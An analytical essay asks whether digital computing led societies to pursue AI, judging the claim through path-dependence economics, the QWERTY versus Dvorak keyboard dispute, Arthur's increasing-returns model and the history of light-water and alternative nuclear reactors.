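# Does a Society's Computing Paradigm Decide Which Technologies It Pursues? The Case of Artificial Intelligence

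## The claim and the ideas needed to judge it

A computing paradigm is the kind of machine, the programming method and the training that a society treats as the normal way to compute. Nearly everywhere today, that means the digital computer, which works on discrete symbols and runs programs that people can copy exactly. Artificial intelligence (AI), the effort to make machines do what takes intelligence in people, grew up on digital computers and still runs on them. Some writers suspect that people pursue AI because they compute with digital machines, and that a society with other machines or other aims would have built something else, perhaps something safer.

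If AI is a by-product of one way of computing, people who fear it could try to change how their society computes, but that effort would be wasted if any society with enough engineers ends up with AI. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent disputes about the future of AI are fundamentally about how technology changes over time, and only superficially about the machines. Earlier technology choices are therefore useful evidence, though indirect, because we can't rerun the history that produced AI with different computers.

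### The argument in premises

Spelled out, the argument goes like this.

1. A society's computing paradigm could have been other than it is.
2. The paradigm decides which approaches to AI succeed, because researchers get results from whatever suits the machines, tools and skills around them. This is the *claim about methods*.
3. The paradigm also decides whether a society pursues AI at all, because people come to want the things that their machines make easy to imagine. This is the *claim about aims*.
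4. The technologies that another paradigm or another aim would have favoured are less dangerous than AI. This is the *claim about safety*.
5. So the danger from AI follows from a choice that could have gone otherwise, and perhaps still can.

Technological determinists think that physics and incentives fix which technologies appear, so they reject the first premise or deny that it matters. The Cosmos Institute quotes a statement of this view, that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses.

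People often make the three named claims together, but each can be true without the others. Two countries might both want AI, one with digital computers and the other with analog ones, and each might develop the kind that suits its hardware. The claim about methods would then be true, but the claim about aims would be false because both countries pursued AI. If instead a country without digital computers never took an interest in AI, but every country that did ended up with the same few methods because only those work, the claim about aims would be true and the claim about methods false.

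The claim about safety is even less closely tied to the claim that the paradigm decides which technologies a society pursues. Even if the paradigm decided nothing, someone with a different goal could design a less dangerous technology on ordinary digital computers. An alternative paradigm could also turn out to be more dangerous, even if paradigms fully determine which technologies get pursued.

The claim also depends on how strictly we read "decides". On a strict reading, a single society that pursued AI without digital computers would refute the claim about aims. It would not refute the weaker claim that a computing paradigm makes some aims more likely, which is much harder to test. Most people who find the argument attractive probably mean the weaker claim, but premise 5 relies on the strict reading.

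### Who comes near to saying it

No single author appears to have made the whole argument. The writers who come closest each make part of it, often alongside material that counts against another part.

The complaint that digital machines get all the attention comes from the science historian George Dyson. In *The Third Law*, Dyson (2019) recalls that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in 1949 about control systems that people could not control. The warning looked misplaced because the first stored-program digital computers, which arrived at about the same time, needed programmers to supervise them directly. Dyson says that people have argued ever since about what digital machines can and cannot do, while analog computing has spread without much notice.

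Dyson uses "analog" more broadly than usual. He includes social networks, and traffic maps that end up steering the drivers who supply their data, because such systems treat streams of bits statistically and in bulk, even though all their code runs on digital computers. His view offers no support for the claim about safety, since he expects analog systems to take control away from people and calls provably good AI a myth. In an essay from the month before, quoted by Pescovitz (2019) in *George Dyson*, he names analog computing as the place to look for "true intelligence, autonomy, and control" in machines. If he is right, a society that had stayed with analog computers might have reached dangerous AI more directly.

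Nadin (2017), in *"In folly ripe. In reason rotten"*, treats the digital computer as one of many possible computers and traces its special status to a mathematical proof. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no mechanical procedure can settle the truth of every mathematical statement. Turing needed an exact definition of a mechanical procedure for his proof, and his definition, the Turing machine, became the model for the digital computer. Nadin objects that this one kind of computation came to stand in for the others and then became the basis of AI. At the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name, "machine" already meant something that manipulates symbols.

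That is a fair case for the claim about methods, at least for early AI. But Nadin also writes that before computers, people compared the brain to clay infused with spirit, hydraulic pumps, clockwork, and the telegraph. If each age models the mind on its newest machine, the habit is much older than the digital computer, and a society with a different paradigm would probably have had its own version of a mechanical mind.

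The same difficulty arises in the work of Lori Emerson, a media scholar who looks in early cybernetics for alternatives to present AI. *Other Cybernetics for Other AIs* (Emerson, 2025) cites British cyberneticians such as Ross Ashby, who held in 1948 that for a biologist the brain is "an acting machine" and not a thinking one. From such material Emerson infers that small, local and materially specific kinds of AI were possible and still are, though she grants that they will probably never be profitable. Yet the wish for thinking machines, at least, did not need digital computers. Emerson's own history of that wish begins in the 13th century with Ramon Llull, who combined religious and philosophical attributes on rotating paper discs, and she adds that the story stays the same whether the tools are paper circles, telephone relays or computer chips.

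The AI research programme may have needed computers. Emerson quotes John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", as writing that once people have thought of a machine that stores its own program, the immediate next step is to study the mind's workings as "abstract computer programs". This states the claim about aims very directly, and it comes from a founder of the field who saw nothing wrong with it. However, it is a single sentence from a hostile book review, written two decades after the Dartmouth workshop.

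Other writers make parts of the claim. Ito, in *Forget about artificial intelligence, extended intelligence is the future*, writes that believers in the singularity, a future in which AI supersedes people, found "a perfect partner in digital computation", which is a weaker claim than calling it a cause. Two papers on unusual kinds of computing describe how the digital model has influenced thinking. *Exploring the landscapes of "computing"* (2020) covers its influence on the meaning of the word "computing", and *What Makes a Computation Unconventional?* (2013) covers its influence on early AI and on philosophers who pictured the mind as software. Evgeny Morozov, in Boston Review (2024), asks what technological agenda computer scientists would have pursued if someone had shielded them from the Cold War. His question comes closest in recent writing to the claim about aims, but he blames funders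 and politics, which could have pushed any kind of machine towards the same ends. Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl, who treat AI as an ideology more than a technology, also blame the aim.

### Digital and analog

A digital computer works on discrete symbols, usually zeros and ones. An analog computer works with continuous physical quantities such as voltages or the angles of turning shafts. Dyson illustrates the difference with the problem of finding the middle of a road. The digital way is to measure the width in some unit, divide by two and accept an answer to the nearest unit. The analog way is to stretch a piece of string across the road and fold it in half. The string's length represents the road's width, and folding it divides that width by two without numbers or a program.

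Dyson concedes that no precise line separates analog from digital computing, and many systems are both. A tree responds continuously to light and water, but its rings give a discrete count of its years. For the argument about AI, the most important difference is that digital symbols can be copied exactly. A second digital computer can hold the same symbols as the first, so it will run the same program on the same data. An analog quantity, such as the length of a piece of string, can never be reproduced exactly. Digital machines also correct errors at each step, while analog machines tolerate them.

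Dyson also contrasts digital machines, which people control by programming them, with analog networks, which learn and have no code. This contrast fits present AI badly, because neural networks running on digital computers learn their behaviour from examples, without a programmer writing it down. Since digital machines can learn too, an argument about the risks of analog machines does not automatically apply to machines that learn, or the reverse.

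### Path dependence and lock-in

The first premise requires that a society can end up with one technology when it could as easily have had another. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on the merits of the options. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. More than half of the world's railway routes have a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, though engineers have usually preferred something broader. The railway pioneer George Stephenson had worked with this gauge on coal tramways near Newcastle and kept using it. As a result, some trains now travel at 300 kilometres per hour on a gauge originally used for horse-drawn carts.

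The gauge lasted for three reasons. Rails and wheels wear out at different times, so each replacement has to fit what is still in use. The equipment is also durable and expensive. And a gauge is more useful to a railway when more of its neighbours share it, because trains can then run from one line to the next. This third reason is an example of increasing returns, where an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Increasing returns can come from buyers, as with connecting railways, or from producers, who make better and cheaper products with practice. The economist Brian Arthur built a model in which increasing returns magnify small early accidents until they determine which technology wins. The result is lock-in, where no single adopter would still gain by switching.

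Computing has obvious counterparts to the rails and wheels. Programs have to fit the machines, programmers have to know the languages, and universities teach what employers use. These are good reasons to expect some path dependence in computing, but they don't show that anybody made a mistake. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1995) distinguish three degrees of path dependence that are easily confused.

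Suppose ten farms in a valley lend one another irrigation pumps, so every pump needs the same coupling. Shops sell two kinds of coupling, A and B.

- **First degree.** A and B work equally well. The first farmer happens to buy A and the others follow. The choice lasts for decades and nobody is worse off for it.
- **Second degree.** After twelve years A's seal starts to rot in the valley's water, which B's would not have done. Nobody could have known this at the start, and refitting now would cost more than the leaks. The farmers have something to regret, but they chose sensibly on what they knew.
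- **Third degree.** Refitting costs each farm 200 and saves it 500. A farmer who refits alone can no longer borrow pumps, which costs him another 400, so he would end up 100 worse off. If all ten refit together, each gains 300. They know this, they could arrange it over an evening, and they go on using A.

Only the third case shows an avoidable mistake, because people passed up an option that they knew was better and could have had. The case would also be third-degree if the farmers had known about the seal when they first bought A and could have agreed on B. A handier name for third-degree cases is "remediable lock-in." If getting the ten farmers to agree cost more than the 3,000 they would gain in total, Liebowitz and Margolis would say that no better option was really available, and the case would be second-degree.

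They think remediable lock-in is rare, since people who can see a better option have reason to organise a switch. For example, the maker of B could sell the first couplings at a loss and earn the money back later. Puffert reports that the economic historian Paul David called third-degree path dependence incoherent. Puffert also objects that the interesting cases usually involve poor foresight, and that the three degrees leave out who wins and who loses.

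Both replies matter for AI. If nobody in the 1950s could have known where digital computing would lead, then choosing it was at worst a case of second-degree path dependence. Society might regret the choice, but that isn't evidence that it ignored a better path it could have recognized at the time.

### Steering towards something safer

The practical side of the argument is called differential technological development. Bostrom (2002) introduced it in *Existential Risks* as the policy of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. He argues that some developers will probably evade a ban on a technology with large commercial potential, but people can still affect how fast technologies arrive and in what order. For example, vaccines should come before engineered pathogens.

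In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) finds Bostrom too dismissive of bans, since a lock is worth having even if it does not stop every burglar. His main objection, though, is that it is hard to sort technologies into protective and dangerous ones. A missile shield, for example, may make the country behind it readier to strike first. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth promoting, partly because it could help against the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would put it on that list today. If careful people have reversed their judgment of the central example in about twenty years, it seems premature to be confident that some untried kind of computing would be safer.

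The proposal for AI follows a general pattern. Technology X does a useful job but causes harm, and its users gain too much from it to give it up. People develop technology Y instead of restricting X or making it safer. Y works on different principles and does the same job without the harm. Replacing coal with solar power is a familiar example.

This works only if Y does the job well enough that people stop using X, and does not bring a comparable harm of its own. If Y is somewhat worse for the individual user, someone also has to compensate for the difference. Liebowitz and Margolis rely on a seller who subsidises early buyers, but that remedy is weak here because a seller cannot easily charge everyone who benefits when a disaster is avoided. Nielsen similarly argues that markets made jet airliners safe quickly after the de Havilland Comet crashes because the danger to passengers was immediate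 and obvious, but that markets do much worse with risks that are slow, diffuse or borne by outsiders.

The argument's historical claim is also in tension with its remedy. The more strongly a computing paradigm constrains which technologies its society pursues, the more plausible premises 2 and 3 become, but the harder it is to move anyone to Y now. Defending both the history and the remedy requires a lock-in that was strong enough to produce AI but can still be undone.

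### Questions for each case

Historical cases can narrow this down if each one faces the same questions.

1. What did people choose, and what else could they have had at the time?
2. What kept the choice in place? Increasing returns, government money and plain superiority can all produce a lasting winner, and only some of these are accidents of history.
3. Was the losing option better, by what measure, and did anyone know it while a switch was still affordable?
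4. Did people later reverse the choice? A reversal shows that the lock-in had limits, and its cost gives some idea of how strong it was.
5. Does the case bear on the claim about methods, the claim about aims or the claim about safety? A story about why one machine beat another usually bears on methods alone, however often people tell it in support of the other two.

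## The typewriter keyboard

QWERTY, the keyboard layout named after the first six letters of its top row, is the standard example of lock-in. David (1985) introduced it to economists in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. He argued that the typewriter industry settled on QWERTY too early and that people have been stuck with a worse keyboard ever since.

### How QWERTY won

Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Each key on his machine swung a metal bar up against the paper, and bars that moved in quick succession tended to jam. The bars struck underneath the carriage, so typists discovered a jam only when they lifted the carriage and found one letter printed over and over. Sholes spent six years improving the machine and rearranged the keys by trial and error to make jams rarer. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production. Its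 mechanics finished the layout and moved R into the top row, which let salesmen quickly type TYPE WRITER using only that row.

Henry Spencer argues in a 1999 newsgroup post, kept at Yarchive, that Sholes only wanted to stop typists from hitting adjacent keys in quick succession, and that this made the keyboard more efficient. He rejects the popular story that Sholes was trying to slow typists down.

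QWERTY's early lead was tiny. The typewriter business came close to bankruptcy in 1878, and David estimates that the United States had barely 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s. Competitors had also found ways to print without typebars, so their keyboards didn't need to prevent jams. Two of them, Hammond and Blickensderfer, sold machines with an "Ideal" keyboard. Its home row was DHIATENSOR, whose ten letters can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as well.

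David's explanation starts with touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s. Its inventors adapted it to Remington's keyboard from the start, and David thinks three features of the growing typing business then locked QWERTY in.

- **Technical interrelatedness.** A typewriter is worth little without someone who knows its layout. Employers bought the machines, but the skill belonged to the typists. Few firms would pay to teach a skill that their staff could take to another employer.
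- **Economies of scale.** Every office that bought a QWERTY machine made QWERTY training more valuable, and every new QWERTY typist made the machines more useful to the next office. Expectations probably helped too, since anyone who expected QWERTY to win had a reason to choose it.
- **Near-irreversibility of training.** Typists could not cheaply relearn the keyboard. Manufacturers, by contrast, could change a layout more and more cheaply, so they fitted their machines to the typists.

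Puffert finds the same three conditions behind the railway gauge. In the case of the keyboard, the most durable equipment was the typists' memory.

To argue that QWERTY was a bad choice, David relies on the layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932, which puts the most common letters under the most convenient fingers. He reports that US Navy experiments in the 1940s showed that the gain in speed would repay the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. He concludes that competition drove the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

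### Arthur's model

David's history leaves open whether such a small lead could decide a market, a question Brian Arthur addresses with his model of increasing returns. He set out the model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and then in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Page's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* reports that the 1989 paper has over 13,000 citations.

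Two technologies, A and B, compete for people who arrive one at a time in random order. Each person chooses on arrival and keeps that choice permanently. Half are type R, who privately prefer A, and half are type S, who privately prefer B. A person's payoff is the private value they place on the technology they choose, plus a bonus for each person who has already chosen it.

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
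|---|---|---|
| Type R | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
| Type S | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of earlier adopters of A and B, and r and s are the bonuses per earlier adopter for R and S. R privately prefers A, so aR is larger than bR, and S privately prefers B, so bS is larger than aS.

At first each type follows its own taste. An S adopter gives up B when aS + s × nA is larger than bS + s × nB, which rearranges to:

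nA − nB > (bS − aS) / s

So S adopters choose A once its lead exceeds their private preference for B divided by the bonus. R adopters already choose A, so from then on everyone chooses it, and each new adopter lengthens the lead. Likewise, B locks in when nB − nA exceeds (aR − bR) / r.

Suppose type R values technology A at 10 and B at 5, type S values A at 5 and B at 10, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 2 to its value. A lead must exceed 2.5 adopters to outweigh a person's own preference of 5, so a lead of three is enough. If three Rs come first, they all choose A. The fourth person, an S, then gets 5 + 3 × 2 = 11 from A and 10 from B, so they choose A, as does everyone after them. If three Ss come first, everyone chooses B. If the types alternate, neither technology gets more than one adopter ahead, so each person chooses the one they prefer. Three Rs and three Ss can therefore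 split 6–0, 0–6 or 3–3, depending only on the order in which they arrive.

Before lock-in, A's lead moves like the number of heads minus the number of tails in a series of tosses. It eventually reaches three in one direction or the other, after nine arrivals on average. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats this as the gambler's ruin problem, in which two players bet on tosses until one runs out of money. A's chance of winning is the lead B needs divided by the sum of the leads A and B need, which here is 3/6. If type S instead values A at 3 and B at 12, A needs a lead of five while B still needs three, so A's chance falls to 3/8. Stronger preferences therefore change the odds, but the order of arrival still determines which technology wins.

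A small subsidy could tip the market early on, but not after lock-in, because the gap keeps widening. Arthur also identifies cases without lock-in. If the bonus is zero, or if popularity makes a technology less attractive, each technology ends up with about half of the market. They can also share the market if the bonus stops after enough people have adopted.

### How the better option can lose

In the numerical example A and B are mirror images, so whichever wins, nobody has made a mistake. To show that the worse technology can win, Arthur uses a simpler case in which everyone has the same tastes. His payoffs begin like this:

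| Earlier adopters of the technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |

The first person chooses A, which offers a benefit of 10, over B, which offers 4. The next person faces at least as large a gap and also chooses A. B never gets its first adopter, although with more than thirty adopters it would offer more than A. A large group therefore ends up with the worse technology even though each person chose sensibly.

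Liebowitz and Margolis object that this depends on what people know. If payoffs depend on how many people eventually join, and everyone knows the payoff table and expects many to join, then each person can see that B will be better and has a reason to choose it. But if everyone has to choose at once and expects the others to pick A, A is still each person's best choice, so knowing the table helps only if people also trust one another to act on it.

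Arthur told Liebowitz and Margolis that he meant instead that each payoff depends only on earlier adopters. They ask how either technology would then get started, since anyone who knows the table would rather wait than go first. Arthur's main model avoids the problem by making people choose as soon as they arrive.

Liebowitz and Margolis's own answer is again that an owner could subsidise the early adopters. A hundred adopters of A would gain 1,450 in total and a hundred adopters of B 1,750, so B's owner could afford to offer more. (They give 2,090 for B, apparently because they count an eleventh group of ten.) The subsidy works only if the owner can foresee the gains and raise the money.

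### Was Dvorak's keyboard better?

If the Navy's figure is right, it is a problem for David's argument as well as for QWERTY. An employer who could recover the cost of retraining in ten days would not need anyone else to switch. The firm could buy Dvorak machines, retrain its own typists and be ahead within a month. Few typists would leave that quickly, and their Dvorak skills would be of little use in offices full of QWERTY machines. According to an undated report in Time, most typewriter manufacturers could supply Dvorak machines, but buyers had taken only 1,000. Either employers were ignoring an easy profit or the gain was much smaller than the Navy thought.

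Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, argue for the second explanation. They re-examined the typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak. They also object to who ran the Navy tests. According to JLW Newsletter's *History & Technology*, Lieutenant-Commander August Dvorak, the Navy's leading time-and-motion expert and the holder of the layout's patent, ran them himself. His patent is a reason to want the tests repeated independently, though it doesn't show that they were dishonest.

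Time's *Goods & Services* (1955) reported that the US government would soon test the claim that Dvorak's layout made the average typist 35 percent faster. Earle Strong ran that test for the General Services Administration and published it in 1956. He retrained ten government typists on Dvorak, and they needed more than 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, just to get back to their old QWERTY speed. He then trained them further alongside ten QWERTY typists who were also practising to get faster, and the QWERTY group improved more. The comparison group matters because typists who get weeks of extra practice will probably speed up on any keyboard. Still, ten people in each group is a small sample.

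Liebowitz and Margolis cite three later ergonomic studies that found Dvorak faster on average, by 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent. At 5 percent, a typist saves about three minutes in every hour. If retraining takes 100 hours, as in Strong's test, the typist needs about 2,100 hours of typing to make up that time, roughly a year of full-time work. Even this estimate favors Dvorak, because Strong's typists had only regained their old speed after 100 hours. Few employers would have found retraining attractive.

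QWERTY may not be the best layout for someone who has never typed, because a beginner has nothing to unlearn. In the undated Time report, teachers at the University of Chicago's elementary school announced that children learned twice as fast on Dvorak. If this held up, it would be a real disadvantage of QWERTY, but an announcement by teachers is weak evidence. An Economist article, reposted by the Independent Institute, went too far in the other direction when it called the QWERTY standard efficient. The experiments mostly show that switching isn't worth the trouble for people who already type.

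### David's reply

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replies that his critics have conflated path dependence with inefficiency, though a process can be path dependent without being inefficient. He says he raised the subject because he wanted economists to take history seriously, not because he was obsessed with inefficiency.

He also says that Liebowitz and Margolis confuse path dependence with chaos. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference at the start leads to very different results, even without any randomness. Arthur's market always starts with zero adopters of each technology, and chance events along the way decide the winner.

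David is right about the concept. In Arthur's mirror-image example, history fully determines the outcome, and nobody is worse off for it. But David himself called QWERTY the "wrong system" in 1985, with "wrong" in italics. In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), Liebowitz and Margolis call the claim that markets get stuck with outdated choices the "juicy version" of path dependence. David's reply defends the plainer version, in which history affects the outcome, and gives no new reason to think that typists would have been better off with Dvorak. In his first article, David did warn that his story was only an illustration and could not establish how much of the world works this way.

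So QWERTY is good evidence that an early lead can last for a century, but not that the lead did much harm. Under Liebowitz and Margolis's three degrees, it looks like first-degree path dependence, or perhaps a mild case of second-degree.

### Groups in the laboratory

An experimenter can repeat a choice that happened only once in history. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan used experiments to test whether people in a market stay with an inferior product. In experiments of this kind, a group chooses repeatedly between two platforms, one better than the other, and each platform becomes more valuable to its users as more people join.

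Hossain and Morgan found no group that stayed stuck on the worse product. They conclude that the danger of a QWERTY effect "lies more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets (quoted in Jane Takes On History, *Battle of the Keys*, 2021).

The result counts against the idea that people are stuck whenever they need to switch together. But laboratory participants can change platform from one round to the next, while Strong's typists needed weeks to recover their old speed. The groups are also far smaller than a national labour market, and participants can usually learn which platform pays more by trying it. These experiments therefore test the need to coordinate but leave out most of what David means by irreversibility. They can't rule out lock-in where switching is slow and expensive, or where nobody knows what the alternative would be worth.

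### Keyboards and computers

Computing resembles that last situation more than typing does. Arthur separates conventions, such as keyboard layouts, from technologies that improve as people use them. Dvorak's layout was complete in 1932, so Strong could still test it fairly more than twenty years later. A type of computer that loses early can't be tested fairly decades later, because engineers stop improving it and work on the winner instead. If the winner is better today, the reason may be that it received those extra decades of work.

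Liebowitz and Margolis call arguments of this sort "hypothetical path dependence" and object that nobody can refute them, because nobody knows what the neglected technology would have become. They are right, but for the same reason nobody can show that the winning technology was the better choice. We therefore can't use the keyboard's history to determine whether people abandoned a better kind of computer.

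The keyboard example also bears only on the claim about methods. If the Ideal keyboard had become the standard in the 1890s, offices would still have bought typewriters and used them to write the same letters.

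## Light-water nuclear reactors

Nuclear power is a better test than the QWERTY keyboard of whether lock-in makes a technology more dangerous, because keyboards pose little risk to typists. Most of the world's power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry heat out of the core. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that this type dominates largely because the US Navy adopted it early and developed it heavily, even though experts consider other types better. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* adds that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. If both are right, there is at least one clear precedent for lock-in making a technology more dangerous.

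### How the reactors differ

In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which releases heat and more neutrons. Slow neutrons are best at splitting uranium, so most reactors contain a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons down. A *coolant* carries the heat away, usually to make steam for a turbine.

| Type | Moderator | Coolant | Usual fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | The same water | Enriched uranium |
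| Heavy water | Water made with a heavier form of hydrogen | Usually heavy water | Natural uranium |
| Gas-graphite | Graphite | Carbon dioxide | Natural or slightly enriched uranium |
| High-temperature gas | Graphite | Helium | Enriched uranium in coated particles |
| Molten salt | Often graphite | Molten fluoride salt | Uranium, sometimes with thorium, dissolved in the salt |

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that slow neutrons split easily. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons to sustain a chain reaction in natural uranium, so light-water reactors need uranium enriched to a few percent uranium-235. Heavy water and graphite absorb fewer neutrons, which made them attractive to countries without enrichment plants.

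All five types share a hazard called decay heat. After the chain reaction stops, radioactive fragments in the fuel keep releasing heat, at first at 6 or 7 percent of full power, falling to about half a percent after a day. For a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a percent is still 15 megawatts. Most light-water reactors need pumps to remove this heat. At Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011, the fuel melted because cooling failed after the chain reaction had stopped.

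A passively safe reactor removes decay heat without pumps, outside power or operators. High-temperature gas reactors do this by spreading the fuel thinly through a lot of graphite, so that heat escapes through the walls before the fuel gets too hot. The fuel particles are about a millimetre wide and have layers of carbon and silicon carbide that hold in the radioactive products.

Molten-salt reactors use a different safety mechanism. The Taiwanese news portal 蕃新聞's *大陸發展下一代核電 全球首座釷基熔鹽實驗堆 2035年前拚百MW示範發電* (2026) describes a plug of frozen salt below the reactor. If the reactor overheats, the plug melts and the liquid fuel drains into a tank, where the reaction stops. The salt also stays near atmospheric pressure, so there is no high-pressure water to burst out.

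### How light water got its lead

Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, needed a compact power source for submarines. Water suited him because it is both moderator and coolant, which keeps the core small. He also had an alternative in the sodium-cooled reactor that General Electric had begun designing in 1946. According to the Naval Submarine League, the Navy built a full-scale prototype of that design on land and then used the design at sea in the submarine Seawolf. The Navy soon replaced Seawolf's reactor with a water-cooled one like that of Nautilus, its first nuclear submarine, which had sailed in 1955.

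In 1953 the government cancelled a reactor meant for an aircraft carrier, and the Atomic Energy Commission had Rickover's team turn the design into a civilian power station. The station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in December 1957. Its electricity was expensive, but the project gave American manufacturers a working design and people who knew how to build it.

Rickover may not have thought that light water was the best choice on land. At a congressional hearing in April 1957, a representative asked which civil reactor he would pick, and he answered "Gas cooled." Several committee members who liked gas-cooled reactors were pressing him, so I wouldn't put much weight on his answer. Still, it fits Cowan's view that light water owed its start to the needs of submarines.

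The United States then turned to exports, agreeing in 1958 to provide Euratom, the European atomic energy community, with loans and enriched uranium for American-type reactors. The uranium came from plants the government had built for nuclear weapons, so no private competitor could have matched the offer.

The manufacturers then began to subsidise buyers in the United States. In December 1963, General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price, so that the utility only had to "turn the key". General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen of these turnkey plants and lost a lot of money on them. By the later 1960s, utilities were ordering dozens of light-water reactors without a fixed price.

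In the 1960s, the companies with money to subsidize a reactor design were selling light-water reactors, so the subsidy went to the design that already led. Liebowitz and Margolis instead expect an owner's subsidy to help a better technology overtake an inferior leader.

Each reactor order made the next one easier. Manufacturers learned how to build the plants, operators how to run them, and regulators what to ask. Buyers also learned what the technology was worth to them, which Arthur's simple model assumes they already know. A cautious utility might reasonably choose a reactor with known faults over one whose faults nobody had found yet. Cowan concludes that light water was entrenched by the time its rivals were ready for the market.

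Nuclear Engineering International accepts Cowan's account and adds that, in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate. Britain and France had both chosen gas-cooled, graphite-moderated reactors, which ran on natural uranium and could make the plutonium both governments wanted for bombs. In *Political Designs*, a study of French reactors and national policy, Hecht (2019) writes that "technological determinism is dead" in science and technology studies.

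That seems right for the choice between reactor types. But the US Navy chose compact reactors because it wanted submarines, and Britain and France chose graphite ones because they wanted plutonium. A preference for a particular reactor didn't lead any of them to take up nuclear energy, so this history doesn't support the claim about aims.

### How the rivals performed

The Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment ran at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from 1965 to 1969. It used several fuels, including uranium-233, and supplied data on the physics, chemistry and corrosion of molten salts, according to the Greek news site Newsbeast's *Η Κίνα άνοιξε τον δρόμο και η Τουρκία μπαίνει στο παιχνίδι*. It produced about 8 megawatts of heat and no electricity. Engineers found small cracks in metal that had touched the salt. In 1994, workers discovered that uranium had escaped from the stored salt into a charcoal filter.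 The experiment showed that a small molten-salt reactor could run for years, but not how a large one would perform over several decades.

Fort St Vrain in Colorado was a full-size test of the high-temperature gas-cooled reactor. It was designed to produce 330 megawatts of electricity and ran commercially from 1979 to 1989. Water kept leaking into the core from the bearings of the helium blowers, and over its life the plant generated only around 15 percent of what it could have produced at constant full power. It never had a meltdown, but an electricity company could hardly recommend it.

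Germany tried pebble-bed reactors, a high-temperature gas-cooled design whose fuel is formed into spheres about the size of billiard balls. The experimental AVR at Jülich produced 13 megawatts of electricity and ran from 1966 to 1988, according to *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant* by GRS, Germany's nuclear safety organisation. In 1978 a leaking steam generator let more than 20 tonnes of water into the reactor. Measurements in the 1980s showed that parts of the core were far hotter than the operators had calculated. The commercial successor, THTR-300, closed in 1989 for technical, safety and economic reasons after running for the equivalent of only 423 days at full power.

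Claims that the designs that lost to light water were safer need to specify which designs, because the gas-graphite reactors had worse accidents. In 1957 a fire in an air-cooled graphite reactor that the British government had built at Windscale, England, to make plutonium spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland. Fuel melted in gas-graphite reactors at Saint-Laurent, France, in 1969 and 1980. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 also used graphite, but its coolant was water.

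Heavy water has the best claim to being an overlooked success. Canada built its whole nuclear industry on heavy-water reactors, which were among the most reliable in the world in the 1980s. Light water later improved a great deal. World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* (2026) puts the average capacity factor, the share of possible output that reactors delivered, at 83.7 percent in 2025. The figure covers all reactor types, but most are light-water. We can't tell how much of this performance is due to the design and how much to decades of practice, which heavy water had less of.

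### The Chinese reactors

China has built two of the neglected types. The first is the HTR-PM, a pebble-bed plant at Shidao Bay. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* reports that in August and September 2023, operators deliberately cut off cooling to each of the plant's two reactors in turn. Each reactor was producing 200 megawatts of heat, out of a design maximum of 250. The helium blowers and water pumps stopped, and both reactors cooled down without emergency cooling.

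The main reason is that the Chinese core produces only about 3.2 megawatts of heat per cubic metre, roughly a thirtieth as much as a pressurised-water reactor, the most common light-water type. An hour after shutdown, decay heat is around 1.5 percent of full power. That comes to about 1.4 megawatts per cubic metre in the pressurised-water core and about 50 kilowatts in the Chinese one, which is little enough to escape through the reactor's walls.

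The shutdown rods dropped into the core during these tests, so they tested whether the reactor could lose its decay heat, but not whether it could also shut itself down without the rods. A Japanese test partly addressed the second question. On 27 March 2024, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) stopped all the gas circulators of a 30-megawatt test reactor at full power. According to JAEA, the operators also blocked the control rods, and the reactor's power still fell to about zero. However, they left the vessel's outer cooling system on. They had switched that off as well in an earlier test, in 2022, but with the reactor at 30 percent power.

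These tests are better evidence than a design study because the engineers caused the failure they were worried about and observed the result. But the tests cover only one kind of failure. GRS says the HTR-PM has "inherently safe characteristics" but is not an inherently safe reactor. Air that gets into the core can oxidise the graphite, although significant early damage would take two leaks at once. Water can also oxidise the graphite, and it can speed up the chain reaction. The plant has no pressure-tight containment building, so it depends on the fuel coatings to hold in most of the radioactive material.

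The HTR-PM took eleven years to build. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Shidao Bay 1*, it can deliver 150 megawatts to the grid instead of the planned 200. The Chinese researchers estimate that its electricity costs about 20 percent more than a pressurised-water plant's, but they expect mass production to close the gap.

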